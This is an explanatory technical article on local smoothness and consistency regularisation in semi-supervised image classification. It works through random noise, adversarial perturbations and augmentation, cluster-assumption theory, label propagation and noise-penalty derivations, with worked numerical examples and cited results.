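# Local smoothness in semi-supervised learning: random noise, adversarial perturbations and image augmentation

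## What are semi-supervised learning and local smoothness?

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In image classification, a label names what a picture shows. Pictures are easy to collect with cameras and web crawlers, but a person has to label each one, and in medicine that person may have to be a doctor. The labelled share is usually small, around 1 to 10 percent of the examples according to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020). The idea goes back to the 1970s, and its earliest form was perhaps self-training, according to *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2021). In self-training, a model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, adds its most confident predictions to the training set and trains again.

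A classifier is locally smooth if its predicted class probabilities barely change when an input is slightly altered. Unlabelled pictures work as well as labelled ones for checking this, because the check only compares the classifier's outputs for a picture and an altered copy. Any change made to the copy is called a perturbation, and a training penalty on the difference between the two outputs is called a consistency loss. Researchers usually call this approach consistency regularisation or consistency training.

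### The usual test cases

In most experiments in this field, researchers take a fully labelled dataset, discard most of the labels and see how much of the lost accuracy they can recover. The most common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, deer, horses and ships (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Of these, 50,000 are training images and 10,000 are test images. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard set-up, in which 5,000 of the training images form a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, 4,000 keep their labels (400 per class) and the remaining 41,000 lose theirs.

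The second benchmark is SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of small photographs in which the task is to identify the central digit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra ones. Researchers usually keep only 1,000 of the training labels. With 7,325 images in the validation set, that leaves 64,932 unlabelled images. Oliver and colleagues criticise a validation set seven times the size of the labelled training set as unrealistic, since anyone with 7,000 more labels would train on them.

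Results are given as test error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong. Using only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Oliver and colleagues obtained an average test error of 20.26 percent, equivalent to 2,026 of the 10,000 test images. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, had a baseline error of 34.85 percent with the same number of labels and a different network. Their error fell to 6.05 percent with all 50,000 labels, and the gap between those two figures shows how much unlabelled images could help. Because the two 4,000-label baselines differ so much, an error rate means little without a baseline from the same network, tuned with the same care.

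### The classifier as a function

An unlabelled CIFAR-10 image, such as a photograph of a horse, is a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. The classifier is a function $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ that turns this list into ten probabilities, one per class, which add up to one. Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the classifier's output for the horse photograph is 0.9 for horse, 0.1 for deer and almost zero for the other eight classes.

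The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two most probable classes tie. Suppose a dial gradually alters the photograph, and each turn shifts 0.2 of probability from horse to deer. After 1.9 turns, the classifier still predicts horse, by 0.52 to 0.48. After two turns, the classes tie and the image is on the boundary. Turning the dial slightly further changes the prediction to deer.

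The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, describes how fast each output changes with each input. For CIFAR-10 it has ten rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns, one per colour value. Suppose that in the horse row the entries for two colour values are 0.5 and −2. Adding 0.01 to the first value raises the horse probability by about 0.005. Adding the same amount to the second lowers it by about 0.02, from 0.9 to 0.88, which is four times as large a change.

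To compare whole lists of probabilities, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.88, 0.12) it is about 0.002. If a harsher perturbation lowers the horse probability to 0.6, the divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.226, more than a hundred times as much. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping these two gives 0.311.

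### The consistency loss

Nearly all the methods in this field minimise some version of one objective:

$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{labelled}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} D\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the $N_l$ labelled images, which is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct class $y$. The right-hand term is the consistency loss, which averages a divergence $D$ between the predictions for $x$ and its perturbed copy $\tilde{x}$ over $N$ images, which need no labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the only labelled image is one whose true class gets probability 0.7, its loss is −log 0.7, or 0.357. If the only unlabelled image is the horse, whose predicted probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6, its consistency loss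 is 0.226, and with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 0.583.

Taken alone, the consistency loss has a useless solution. A classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every picture never changes its output, so it has zero consistency loss. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, noted that the loss doesn't restrict any single prediction, and they added a penalty that pushes each prediction towards one class. The labelled term also works against the useless solution, provided the network has time to learn from the labels. Laine and Aila started the weight $\lambda$ at zero and raised it slowly over the first 80 passes through the training set, because when they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it classified nothing meaningfully. Not every method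 needs such a schedule, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, kept the weight at 1 in all their experiments.

The divergence $D$ also varies. Laine and Aila used the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities, which did slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy in their tests. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, which measures how spread out that distribution is. When the first distribution is held fixed, its entropy is constant, so training with cross-entropy or KL divergence changes the weights in exactly the same way.

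The prediction on the original photograph is usually held fixed, as the hat on $\hat\theta$ in the formula indicates. Training lowers a loss by using its gradient, the set of derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example, the classifier gives horse 0.9 on the original photograph and 0.6 on the perturbed one. Training can close this gap by raising the 0.6 or lowering the 0.9, and if gradients pass through both predictions, it will do some of each. But the prediction on the original is probably the better of the two, so lowering it is undesirable. Treating $\hat\theta$ as a frozen copy of the current weights makes the 0.9 a target that stands in for the missing label. Both predictions come from the same network, so the next training step computes a new target.

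The support for freezing the unperturbed prediction is mostly empirical. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, found that their classifier did better on new data when they froze it, and later work has largely done the same. The argument for freezing is weaker when both copies carry noise, as in Laine and Aila's method, because neither prediction is clean.

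A target can also be wrong. If the classifier had classified the horse as a deer with probability 0.9, the same loss would train it to classify the perturbed horse as a deer too. Whether stability helps therefore depends on how the classes are distributed among the inputs. The usual premise is the cluster assumption, which holds that points connected by a path through densely populated regions usually share a class.

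### Three kinds of perturbation

The objective leaves open how to make the perturbed copy $\tilde{x}$, and much of the research concerns this choice.

Random noise adds a small random amount to each of the 3,072 numbers, regardless of the classifier or the content of the image. The photograph becomes a slightly grainy picture of the same horse.

An adversarial perturbation is the change, within a size limit, that alters the prediction most. For the horse, it would mainly change the colour values with the largest effect on the prediction, and a person might see no difference between the original and the altered picture.

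An augmentation is an image transformation that is supposed to leave the label unchanged, such as a mirror flip, a shift, a crop or a change of colour. Shifting the picture of the horse four pixels to the left changes most of its 3,072 numbers, many of them by a lot, but the picture still shows a horse.

Augmentation thus adds information that neither the classifier nor the unlabelled data contain, because a person chooses changes after which an image of a horse still shows a horse.

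### A short chronology

The mathematics behind these semi-supervised methods predates them. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that, for a squared-error loss, adding a little random noise to each input when training a network on labelled data amounts to training without noise but with a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian. The penalty depends only on the inputs and the network, not the labels, though Bishop did not apply it to unlabelled examples.

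Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) took that step in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, and later authors credit them with the first consistency loss of this kind. A pseudo-ensemble is a family of networks made by perturbing one parent network, for instance through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Bachman and colleagues penalised disagreement between members of the family, and applied the penalty to 60,000 images of handwritten digits, of which as few as 100 had labels.

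In 2015 Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training (VAT), a consistency loss that uses a perturbation adversarial to the model's current prediction. Unlike earlier adversarial training, VAT doesn't need the true label to find the perturbation's direction. As a control, they trained with a perturbation of the same length in a random direction, which they called random perturbation training (RPT). Their 2017 paper extended the experiments to CIFAR-10.

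Two groups turned to random image transformations in 2016. Sajjadi and colleagues passed each image through the network four or five times, with dropout and, in some experiments, random crops and rotations, and penalised the squared difference between every pair of outputs. Laine and Aila used only two passes in their Π-model. With small shifts and mirror flips, it cut their CIFAR-10 error at 4,000 labels from 34.85 to 12.36 percent. Much of that drop reflected a weak baseline. When Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the Π-model in 2018 and tuned the baseline with equal effort, the error fell only from 20.26 to 16.37 percent.

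Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the consistency loss and changed the perturbation. Their method, UDA, applies the heavy augmentations that had worked best in supervised learning. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined weak augmentation (flips and small shifts) with strong augmentation (large random combinations of distortions). FixMatch first uses the model to predict the class of the weakly augmented image. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a pseudo-label, a training target for the strongly augmented copy. Using the same code for both methods and 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured an error of 14.01 percent for the Π-model and 4.26 percent for FixMatch. This difference cannot be attributed to the perturbation alone, because FixMatch also uses pseudo-labels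 and a confidence threshold, which the Π-model does not.

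## Why would stability around unlabelled points say anything about their labels?

Unlabelled images carry information about the density $\rho(x)$, which is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare, but a classifier needs $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the input. Learning from unlabelled images therefore requires an assumption that links the two, and if the assumption is false, the images can make the classifier worse. Chapelle et al. (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, set out the assumptions that most of the field uses.

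### The smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions

Ordinary supervised learning already assumes that if two inputs are close, their correct outputs are close too. Without this smoothness assumption, we could learn nothing about new inputs from a finite training set. The assumption is about the true labels, whereas local smoothness is a property of a trained classifier, so training a classifier to be locally smooth has no effect on whether the assumption is true.

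The semi-supervised smoothness assumption limits the claim to dense regions, where points that are close together should have outputs that are close. Labels can then pass from neighbour to neighbour. For example, a hundred photographs of horses might run from a side view to a front view, each slightly different from the one before. If every neighbouring pair shares a label, the first and last photographs share it too, even though their pixel values have little in common. No such chain connects horses to ships, because pictures halfway between the two hardly ever occur.

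Applied to classes, this is the cluster assumption described earlier, where a cluster is a set of points joined by short paths through dense regions. Chapelle et al. also give an equivalent form, low-density separation, which is that the decision boundary should lie where data are sparse. A boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In their example, digits on the boundary between handwritten zeros and ones would look like very elongated zeros, which people seldom write. A class may still have several clusters, such as one of horses in fields and one of horses' heads, because the assumption only rules out clusters that mix classes.

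The manifold assumption holds that the inputs lie roughly on a surface of far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a CIFAR-10-sized photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but if photographs of one object differ only in camera angle and brightness, a few numbers are enough to describe how they vary. This version of the assumption doesn't involve labels. Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, note that other researchers use the same name for the claim that inputs close together along the surface have similar class probabilities. Mey and Loog treat that claim as the cluster assumption under another name.

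Mey and Loog describe a regression result in which knowledge of the surface alone does not improve the worst-case learning rate, because a purely supervised method can adapt to the surface's dimension even without this knowledge. The surface determines how to measure closeness, but learning from unlabelled data still requires an assumption about how labels vary along it.

### The penalty is highest where data are dense

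The consistency loss never computes a density, yet it favours boundaries in sparse regions. To see why, take two classes and let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of class 1. Perturb $x$ by $\varepsilon\omega$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $\omega$ is random noise with mean zero and variance one in every direction. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$f(x + \varepsilon\omega) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\omega \cdot \nabla f(x),$$

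where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, one row of the Jacobian. Squaring this difference and averaging over the noise gives $\varepsilon^2 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, because the products of different noise components average to zero.

The loss then averages over the unlabelled inputs. With very many of them, the average becomes an integral in which each location counts in proportion to its density. After division by $\varepsilon^2$, training amounts to

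$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \int \rho(x)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a labelled example. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, derive this limit for perturbations that move an input along the data manifold, with $x$ replaced by coordinates on the manifold.

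The output of a classifier that separates two classes has to go from 0 to 1 somewhere. Suppose it does so at a constant slope of 5 over a stretch of length 0.2. Where the density is 1.225, the penalty is 1.225 × 5² × 0.2, or about 6.1. Where the density is 0.1, the penalty for the same change is 0.5.

### A worked example in one dimension

Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, with a labelled point of class 0 at $x = 0$ and one of class 1 at $x = 1$. The density is 1.225 on [0, 0.7] and [0.9, 1], and 0.1 in the gap between them, so the gap holds 2 percent of the data.

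The function $f$ with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$ that minimises $\int \rho\, f'^2\,dx$ must have the same product $\rho f'$ everywhere. If this product were larger in one place than in another, shifting a little of the rise to the place where it is smaller would lower the integral. The slope is therefore proportional to $1/\rho$. The integral of $1/\rho$ is 0.8/1.225 + 0.2/0.1, or 2.653, and $f$ must rise by 1, so the slope at each point is $0.377/\rho$.

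| Stretch | Density | Slope of $f$ | Value of $f$ from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 1.225 | 0.308 | 0 to 0.215 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.769 | 0.215 to 0.969 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.225 | 0.308 | 0.969 to 1 |

About three quarters of the rise in $f$ happens in the gap, and $f$ reaches 0.5 at $x$ = 0.776. The penalty is 0.377, compared with 1 for the straight line $f(x) = x$. Without unlabelled data, the straight line would be the natural guess, and its boundary is at $x$ = 0.5.

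If the classes meet in the gap, a boundary at 0.5 mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 24.5 percent of the data, and possibly a little of the gap. A boundary at 0.776 can only make mistakes inside the gap, on at most 1.2 percent of the data. But if the classes meet at 0.5, in the middle of a dense stretch, the boundary at 0.5 makes no mistakes and the one at 0.776 mislabels about 25 percent. The unlabelled data and the penalty are identical in both cases, so only the cluster assumption can justify preferring 0.776.

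### Label propagation and harmonic functions

An older family of methods follows the same principle without a neural network. Label propagation, which Ghosh and Thiery trace to Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), treats each example as a node in a graph and connects similar examples with edges weighted by similarity. Labelled nodes keep their labels, while every other node repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values until the values stop changing.

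Suppose four nodes are in a row, with label 0 at the left end and label 1 at the right. If the two outer edges have weight 1 and the middle edge has weight 0.1, the inner nodes settle at 0.083 and 0.917. The weak edge acts like the gap in the previous example, and five-sixths of the change from 0 to 1 happens across it.

*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) describes two equivalent ways to obtain these values. The first is to minimise $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $u_i$ is the value at node $i$. The second uses random walks that start at an unlabelled node, step to neighbours with probabilities proportional to the edge weights and stop at the first labelled node. The value of the starting node is the average label at which these walks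 end.

The graph penalty depends on the square of the density, because each term requires a pair of points. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) gives its limit for many points and short edges as $\int \rho^2 \|\nabla f\|^2 dx$. The slope in the one-dimensional example is then proportional to $1/\rho^2$, and the boundary moves slightly further, to about 0.798.

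A consistency loss with a frozen target also leads to this squared version if the classifier can take any shape. Training holds the prediction at $x$ fixed and adjusts only the prediction at the perturbed point $z = x + \varepsilon\omega$. It pulls $f(z)$ towards the targets of all the inputs that a perturbation could have moved to $z$, and dense areas contain more of these inputs. Training stops changing $f(z)$ when it equals the density-weighted average of $f$ around $z$, which is the averaging rule of label propagation.

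Ghosh and Thiery show that a function which fits the labels exactly and minimises the penalty is harmonic away from the labelled points. This means that its value at each point equals its average over any small sphere around that point, or equivalently that $\Delta f = 0$, where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate direction. Their equation doesn't include the density $\rho$, so it holds when the density is uniform. For any other density the condition is $\nabla \cdot (\rho \nabla f) = 0$, the many-dimensional form of the rule that $\rho f'$ stays constant.

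They illustrated the result on a unit square with unlabelled points spread uniformly, class 0 on the left side and class 1 on the right. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained with the Π-model, learned the harmonic function for the square, $f(u,v) = u$, where $u$ is the horizontal coordinate and $v$ the vertical. Since the density is the same everywhere, the boundary stays in the middle.

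Label propagation on a graph needs a distance that identifies similar examples, and for images, distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what the pictures show. A consistency loss has an important advantage here because it creates neighbours by perturbing each picture, so the researcher chooses a perturbation instead of a distance.

### Spikes around isolated labels

Nadler and colleagues raised a serious objection to this account. The solution is sensible in one dimension, but in two or more it degenerates as the number of unlabelled points grows while the number of labelled points stays fixed. It becomes almost constant, except for a narrow spike at each labelled point to match the label. Such a function fits every label with almost no penalty, but provides no information about the labels of the unlabelled points.

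The reason is that a steep spike can occupy very little volume. Suppose that $f$ equals 1 nearly everywhere but must fall to 0 at one labelled point, and that it falls linearly over a distance $r$. The squared slope is $1/r^2$. In three dimensions the spike occupies a ball of volume $4.19\,r^3$, so with a density of 1 the penalty is $4.19\,r$. Shrinking $r$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the penalty from 0.42 to 0.042, and shrinking it further brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. In one dimension the spike has length $2r$ and the penalty is $2/r$, so narrower spikes have higher penalties. In two dimensions, the borderline case, a straight-sided spike has the same penalty at any width, but a logarithmic one can still bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

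Nadler and colleagues showed this effect with 3,000 points drawn from two round clusters in the plane, one per class, with two points labelled in each. The exact solution was almost flat, and classifying points by its sign gave an error of 45 percent. Stopping label propagation after 1,000 rounds, before it had converged, gave an error of 17.1 percent. *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) shows the same nearly constant surface, with spikes at the labelled points, for two labelled and 100,000 unlabelled points on a square.

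In terms of the random walk, the walker wanders so long before it reaches a labelled point that its starting point no longer matters. Calder and colleagues worked out how many labels prevent this. Let $\beta$ be the share of points with labels and $h$ the length scale of the graph's edges. A walker needs about $1/\beta$ steps to find a label and drifts about $h/\sqrt{\beta}$ in that time. On a unit square with $h = 0.05$, the drift is roughly half the width of the square if 1 percent of points have labels, and a tenth if 25 percent do. They proved that the solution is sound when $\beta$ is much larger than $h^2$ and that spikes form when it is much smaller.

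Several fixes exist for graphs. *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) changes the weights so that, in the limit of infinite data, the solution approaches each label continuously. Another fix raises differences to a power greater than the number of dimensions instead of squaring them. Nadler and colleagues suggest penalising higher derivatives, but the order required depends on the dimension of the data manifold, which is usually unknown. Standard consistency losses include none of these fixes, yet networks trained with such losses still learn.

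One possible explanation is that real perturbations have a finite size. If a spike is narrower than the perturbation, perturbed copies of the labelled point land outside it, and their predictions differ from the prediction at the point itself. Nadler and colleagues considered a similar argument for graphs and rejected it. They showed that, with edges of a fixed length, even the one-dimensional problem breaks down as unlabelled data accumulate, because the labelled points make up a vanishing share of the average and their disagreement has a negligible effect on it.

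That rebuttal depends on how the loss averages over examples. Ghosh and Thiery average separately over labelled and unlabelled examples and add the results, so each labelled point keeps its weight however many unlabelled ones there are. They chose this because a single average gave worse results and trouble with convergence. With separate averages, very narrow spikes add a lot to the loss. A bump somewhat wider than the perturbation can still add little if few unlabelled points lie near the labelled one, which is common in high dimensions, so finite perturbations are only a partial answer.

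The network's own bias may matter more. The theorem allows any continuous function, including needles of any width, but a network trained by gradient descent may find broad, simple functions much more easily. Ghosh and Thiery's network on the unit square learned the smooth solution, which fits this explanation, but labels on two opposite sides of a square are a far easier case than a few isolated labels in many dimensions. Some such bias seems necessary because a slightly noisy copy of one photograph almost never coincides with another photograph, so the penalty on small pixel changes cannot by itself carry a label between them. Proofs about consistency training usually assume larger neighbourhoods that overlap, through a property called expansion.

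Flat predictions may also matter less for classification than for regression, because a classifier only has to put each point on the correct side of a threshold. In a 20-dimensional experiment with one label per class, Nadler and colleagues found that adding unlabelled points flattened the predictions but slightly reduced the error at the best possible threshold. They had no theoretical explanation. The best threshold is hard to find without knowing how common each class is.

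### Limits when nothing links inputs to labels

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked what unlabelled data can guarantee without any assumption about labels. They gave the learner exact knowledge of the input density, which no real dataset could provide. In their simplest problem, inputs lie on a line and an unknown cut-off separates the two classes.

A learner that doesn't know the density can place its boundary at the last labelled point of the first class. It then needs at most 300 labels to have an error below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A learner that knows the density can place the boundary where it halves the probability between the nearest labelled points of opposite classes, and then about 185 labels are enough. As the required confidence rises, the advantage of knowing the density approaches a factor of two, and Ben-David and colleagues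 proved that no method can do substantially better for every possible cut-off.

The proof stretches the line until the density is uniform. Cut-offs remain cut-offs after stretching, so clusters and gaps make no difference to the worst case. The benefit in the one-dimensional example above came entirely from assuming that the classes meet in the gap, so the two results are consistent.

Ben-David and colleagues also showed that the lowest-density boundary can be wrong when each class forms a single cluster. If two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means at 0 and 2, the combined density has a single peak at 1, which is also the best boundary. If one curve is wider than the other, the point of lowest density between them can differ from the best boundary, and in one of their examples this raises the error by about a quarter.

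They conjectured that, without assumptions about labels, unlabelled data never reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, for any class of classifiers. Mey and Loog report that later work disproved the conjecture in its general form, but that modified versions hold in many cases. They also describe a problem that can be learned only with an assumption about labels. The inputs lie on a closed curve in the plane, and each class occupies half of it. A learner that knows the curve only has to find the two points where the class changes, but a learner with only labelled points has to allow for curves that wind in any way, and no fixed number of labels is enough for all of them. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) also identified large classes of problems where semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning.

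Ben-David and colleagues argue that, under a strict form of the cluster assumption, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about $d$, the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images $d$ is 3,072, so even this limit allows a very large saving.

### Does the label cause the input?

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Schölkopf and colleagues, uses a different argument to predict which problems will have a useful link between inputs and labels. It assumes that nature's mechanisms are independent, meaning that the distribution of a cause contains no information about how the cause produces its effect.

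Suppose that the input causes the label, as when a chemical's structure determines whether it is toxic. Then $P(x)$ describes the cause and $P(y \mid x)$ describes the mechanism, so a better estimate of the first reveals nothing about the second. Now suppose that the label causes the input. Someone decides to write a 7, and the decision produces the pen strokes. The distribution of inputs is then a mixture,

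$$P(x) = \sum_y P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

with one component per class. Unlabelled examples help to reveal the components, and a few labels can name them. Photographs fit this pattern, since the horse in front of the camera causes the pixel values.

Schölkopf and colleagues compared supervised and semi-supervised regression on existing datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where they judged the label to be a cause (p = 0.0156), but usually made little improvement on the nine where they judged the input to be the cause (p = 0.6523). The first p-value is the smallest that their two-sided test can produce with seven datasets, but the sample is small and the researchers assigned the causal directions themselves.

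The argument also applies only to estimates of $P(y \mid x)$. Mey and Loog note that a classifier's overall error also depends on how often each input occurs, so unlabelled data may reduce the error even when the input causes the label, for instance by helping a limited model fit the regions that matter most.

In many problems, some features cause the label and others result from it. In a medical diagnosis, smoking may cause the disease and a cough may result from it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) shows that the useful information here is in the distribution of the effects given the causes. Unlabelled records help by showing how coughs vary among smokers and among non-smokers, but a better count of smokers alone does not help to predict the disease.

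*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to networks of causes that also include other causes of the label's effects, such as pollen that makes people cough. Counting pollen alone is no more useful than counting smokers, but knowing the pollen level makes coughs more informative. The method learns each causal step separately, uses the learned steps to generate artificial labelled examples, and trains a classifier on these and the real ones. It did better than the methods it was compared with on simulated and real data, but those did not include image methods such as FixMatch. It also requires the causal network to be known in advance.

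## What does random noise smooth?

The earlier two-class calculation showed that small independent noise penalises the squared gradient. The same calculation extends to any number of classes and to noise that changes several colour values together.

### The penalty from small noise

Let $f(x)$ be the list of ten class probabilities and $J$ its Jacobian at $x$. Add a random vector $r$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each colour value varies and which values vary together. For small $r$ the prediction changes by about $Jr$, and the average squared change is

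$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jr\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\top J^\top J\, r\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\, J^\top J\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second step holds because $r^\top J^\top J r$ equals $\mathrm{tr}(r r^\top J^\top J)$ and the average of $r r^\top$ is $\Sigma$. Ghosh and Thiery derive this formula for any perturbation that shrinks smoothly to nothing, so it also covers very small augmentations, whose covariance is concentrated in a few directions.

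Isotropic Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$ to each colour value. The penalty is then $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, where the squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all 30,720 entries of $J$.

If a classifier has two classes and two colour values, and the horse row of its Jacobian is (0.5, −2), as in the earlier example, the deer row must be (−0.5, 2) because the probabilities add up to one. Independent noise gives a penalty of $8.5\,\sigma^2$. If the noise always moves the two values together in the ratio 4 to 1, their effects cancel and the penalty is zero. If the ratio is 1 to −4, with the same total variance, the penalty is $17\,\sigma^2$. The independent noise is isotropic, meaning it favours no direction, so its penalty is the average of the other two.

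Training doesn't require computing the Jacobian. In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) showed that a single noisy copy of each image gives an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian's average squared norm in the limit of small noise. If both copies being compared have independent noise, the variance of their difference doubles, and so does the penalty.

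### Linear and logistic models

In a linear model $f(x) = Wx$, the Jacobian is the weight matrix $W$ at every input, so the penalty becomes $\sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$. This is ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights. It doesn't depend on $x$, so adding unlabelled images doesn't change it. The noise penalty can therefore make use of unlabelled data only if the model's Jacobian varies with the input.

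In logistic regression, the simplest case, the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\cdot x})$, where $\beta$ is the list of weights, and its gradient with respect to the input $x$ is $p(1-p)\beta$. With KL divergence as the consistency loss, Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a penalty of about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2\,p(1-p)$ per input. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.0099 where $p = 0.99$. For weights of a given size, the penalty is therefore lowest when few inputs lie near the boundary, as the cluster assumption requires.

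Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, obtained the same penalty from noise added during labelled training. The penalty does not depend on the labels, so they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, and doing so improved on the best previous results for classifying IMDB film reviews.

### How Bishop's result differs

Bishop's 1995 theorem also concerns noise added during labelled training, but for a squared-error loss, where the labels don't drop out so easily. For one output and a target $t$, expanding to second order gives

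$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+r)-t)^2\big] \approx (f-t)^2 + \sigma^2\Big[\|\nabla f\|^2 + (f-t)\,\Delta f\Big],$$

where $\Delta f$ is again the sum of the second derivatives. (Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.) The squared gradient is the penalty derived above. The last term depends on the label and can be negative. If $f$ = 0.6, $t$ = 1, the slope is 2 and $\Delta f$ = −10, both terms in the bracket equal 4.

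Bishop argues that the last term can be dropped because a sufficiently flexible network, trained on enough data, ends up predicting the average target at each input, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The errors $f - t$ then average out. The equivalence with a Jacobian penalty therefore holds at the end of training but may fail earlier.

In a consistency loss, the target $t$ is the model's own prediction $f(x)$, so $f - t$ is zero from the first step and the last term is absent. The average also runs over all inputs, whereas Bishop's runs only over labelled ones. If the target is frozen, the last term is still zero in the loss, but its derivative with respect to the weights is not, because $f(x)$ changes with the weights while the target stays fixed. This extra gradient term produces the squared density that appeared in the comparison with label propagation.

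Bachman and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, a KL consistency loss has exactly the same effect as applying dropout to the labelled loss, provided the noise leaves the average of $\beta\cdot x$ unchanged. They then tested a deeper network on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, using all 60,000 labels. Standard dropout gave an error of 1.05 percent, and using dropout only in the consistency loss gave 1.08 percent. Much of dropout's benefit in that experiment therefore seems to come from smoothing.

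### Random directions in high dimensions

A random vector of length $\varepsilon$ in $D$ dimensions has components whose squares add up to $\varepsilon^2$. All directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages $\varepsilon^2/D$, and the typical component along any fixed direction is only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{D}$. For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072, so the typical component is about $\varepsilon/55$.

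Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the horse photograph lies at distance 1 from it. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary points straight at it. Whether random noise carries the photograph across the boundary depends only on the noise's component in that direction, which roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\varepsilon/55$.

| Length of noise | Typical movement towards or away from the boundary | Chance of crossing it |
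|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.18 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.3 percent |
| 55 | 1 | 16 percent |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this scaling holds for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. Their theorem also covers cases between random and adversarial. The shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class within a random $m$-dimensional subspace is about $\sqrt{D/m}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. When $m$ is 1 percent of $D$, this factor is only 10, so choosing the best perturbation from even a small subspace is far more effective than adding random noise.

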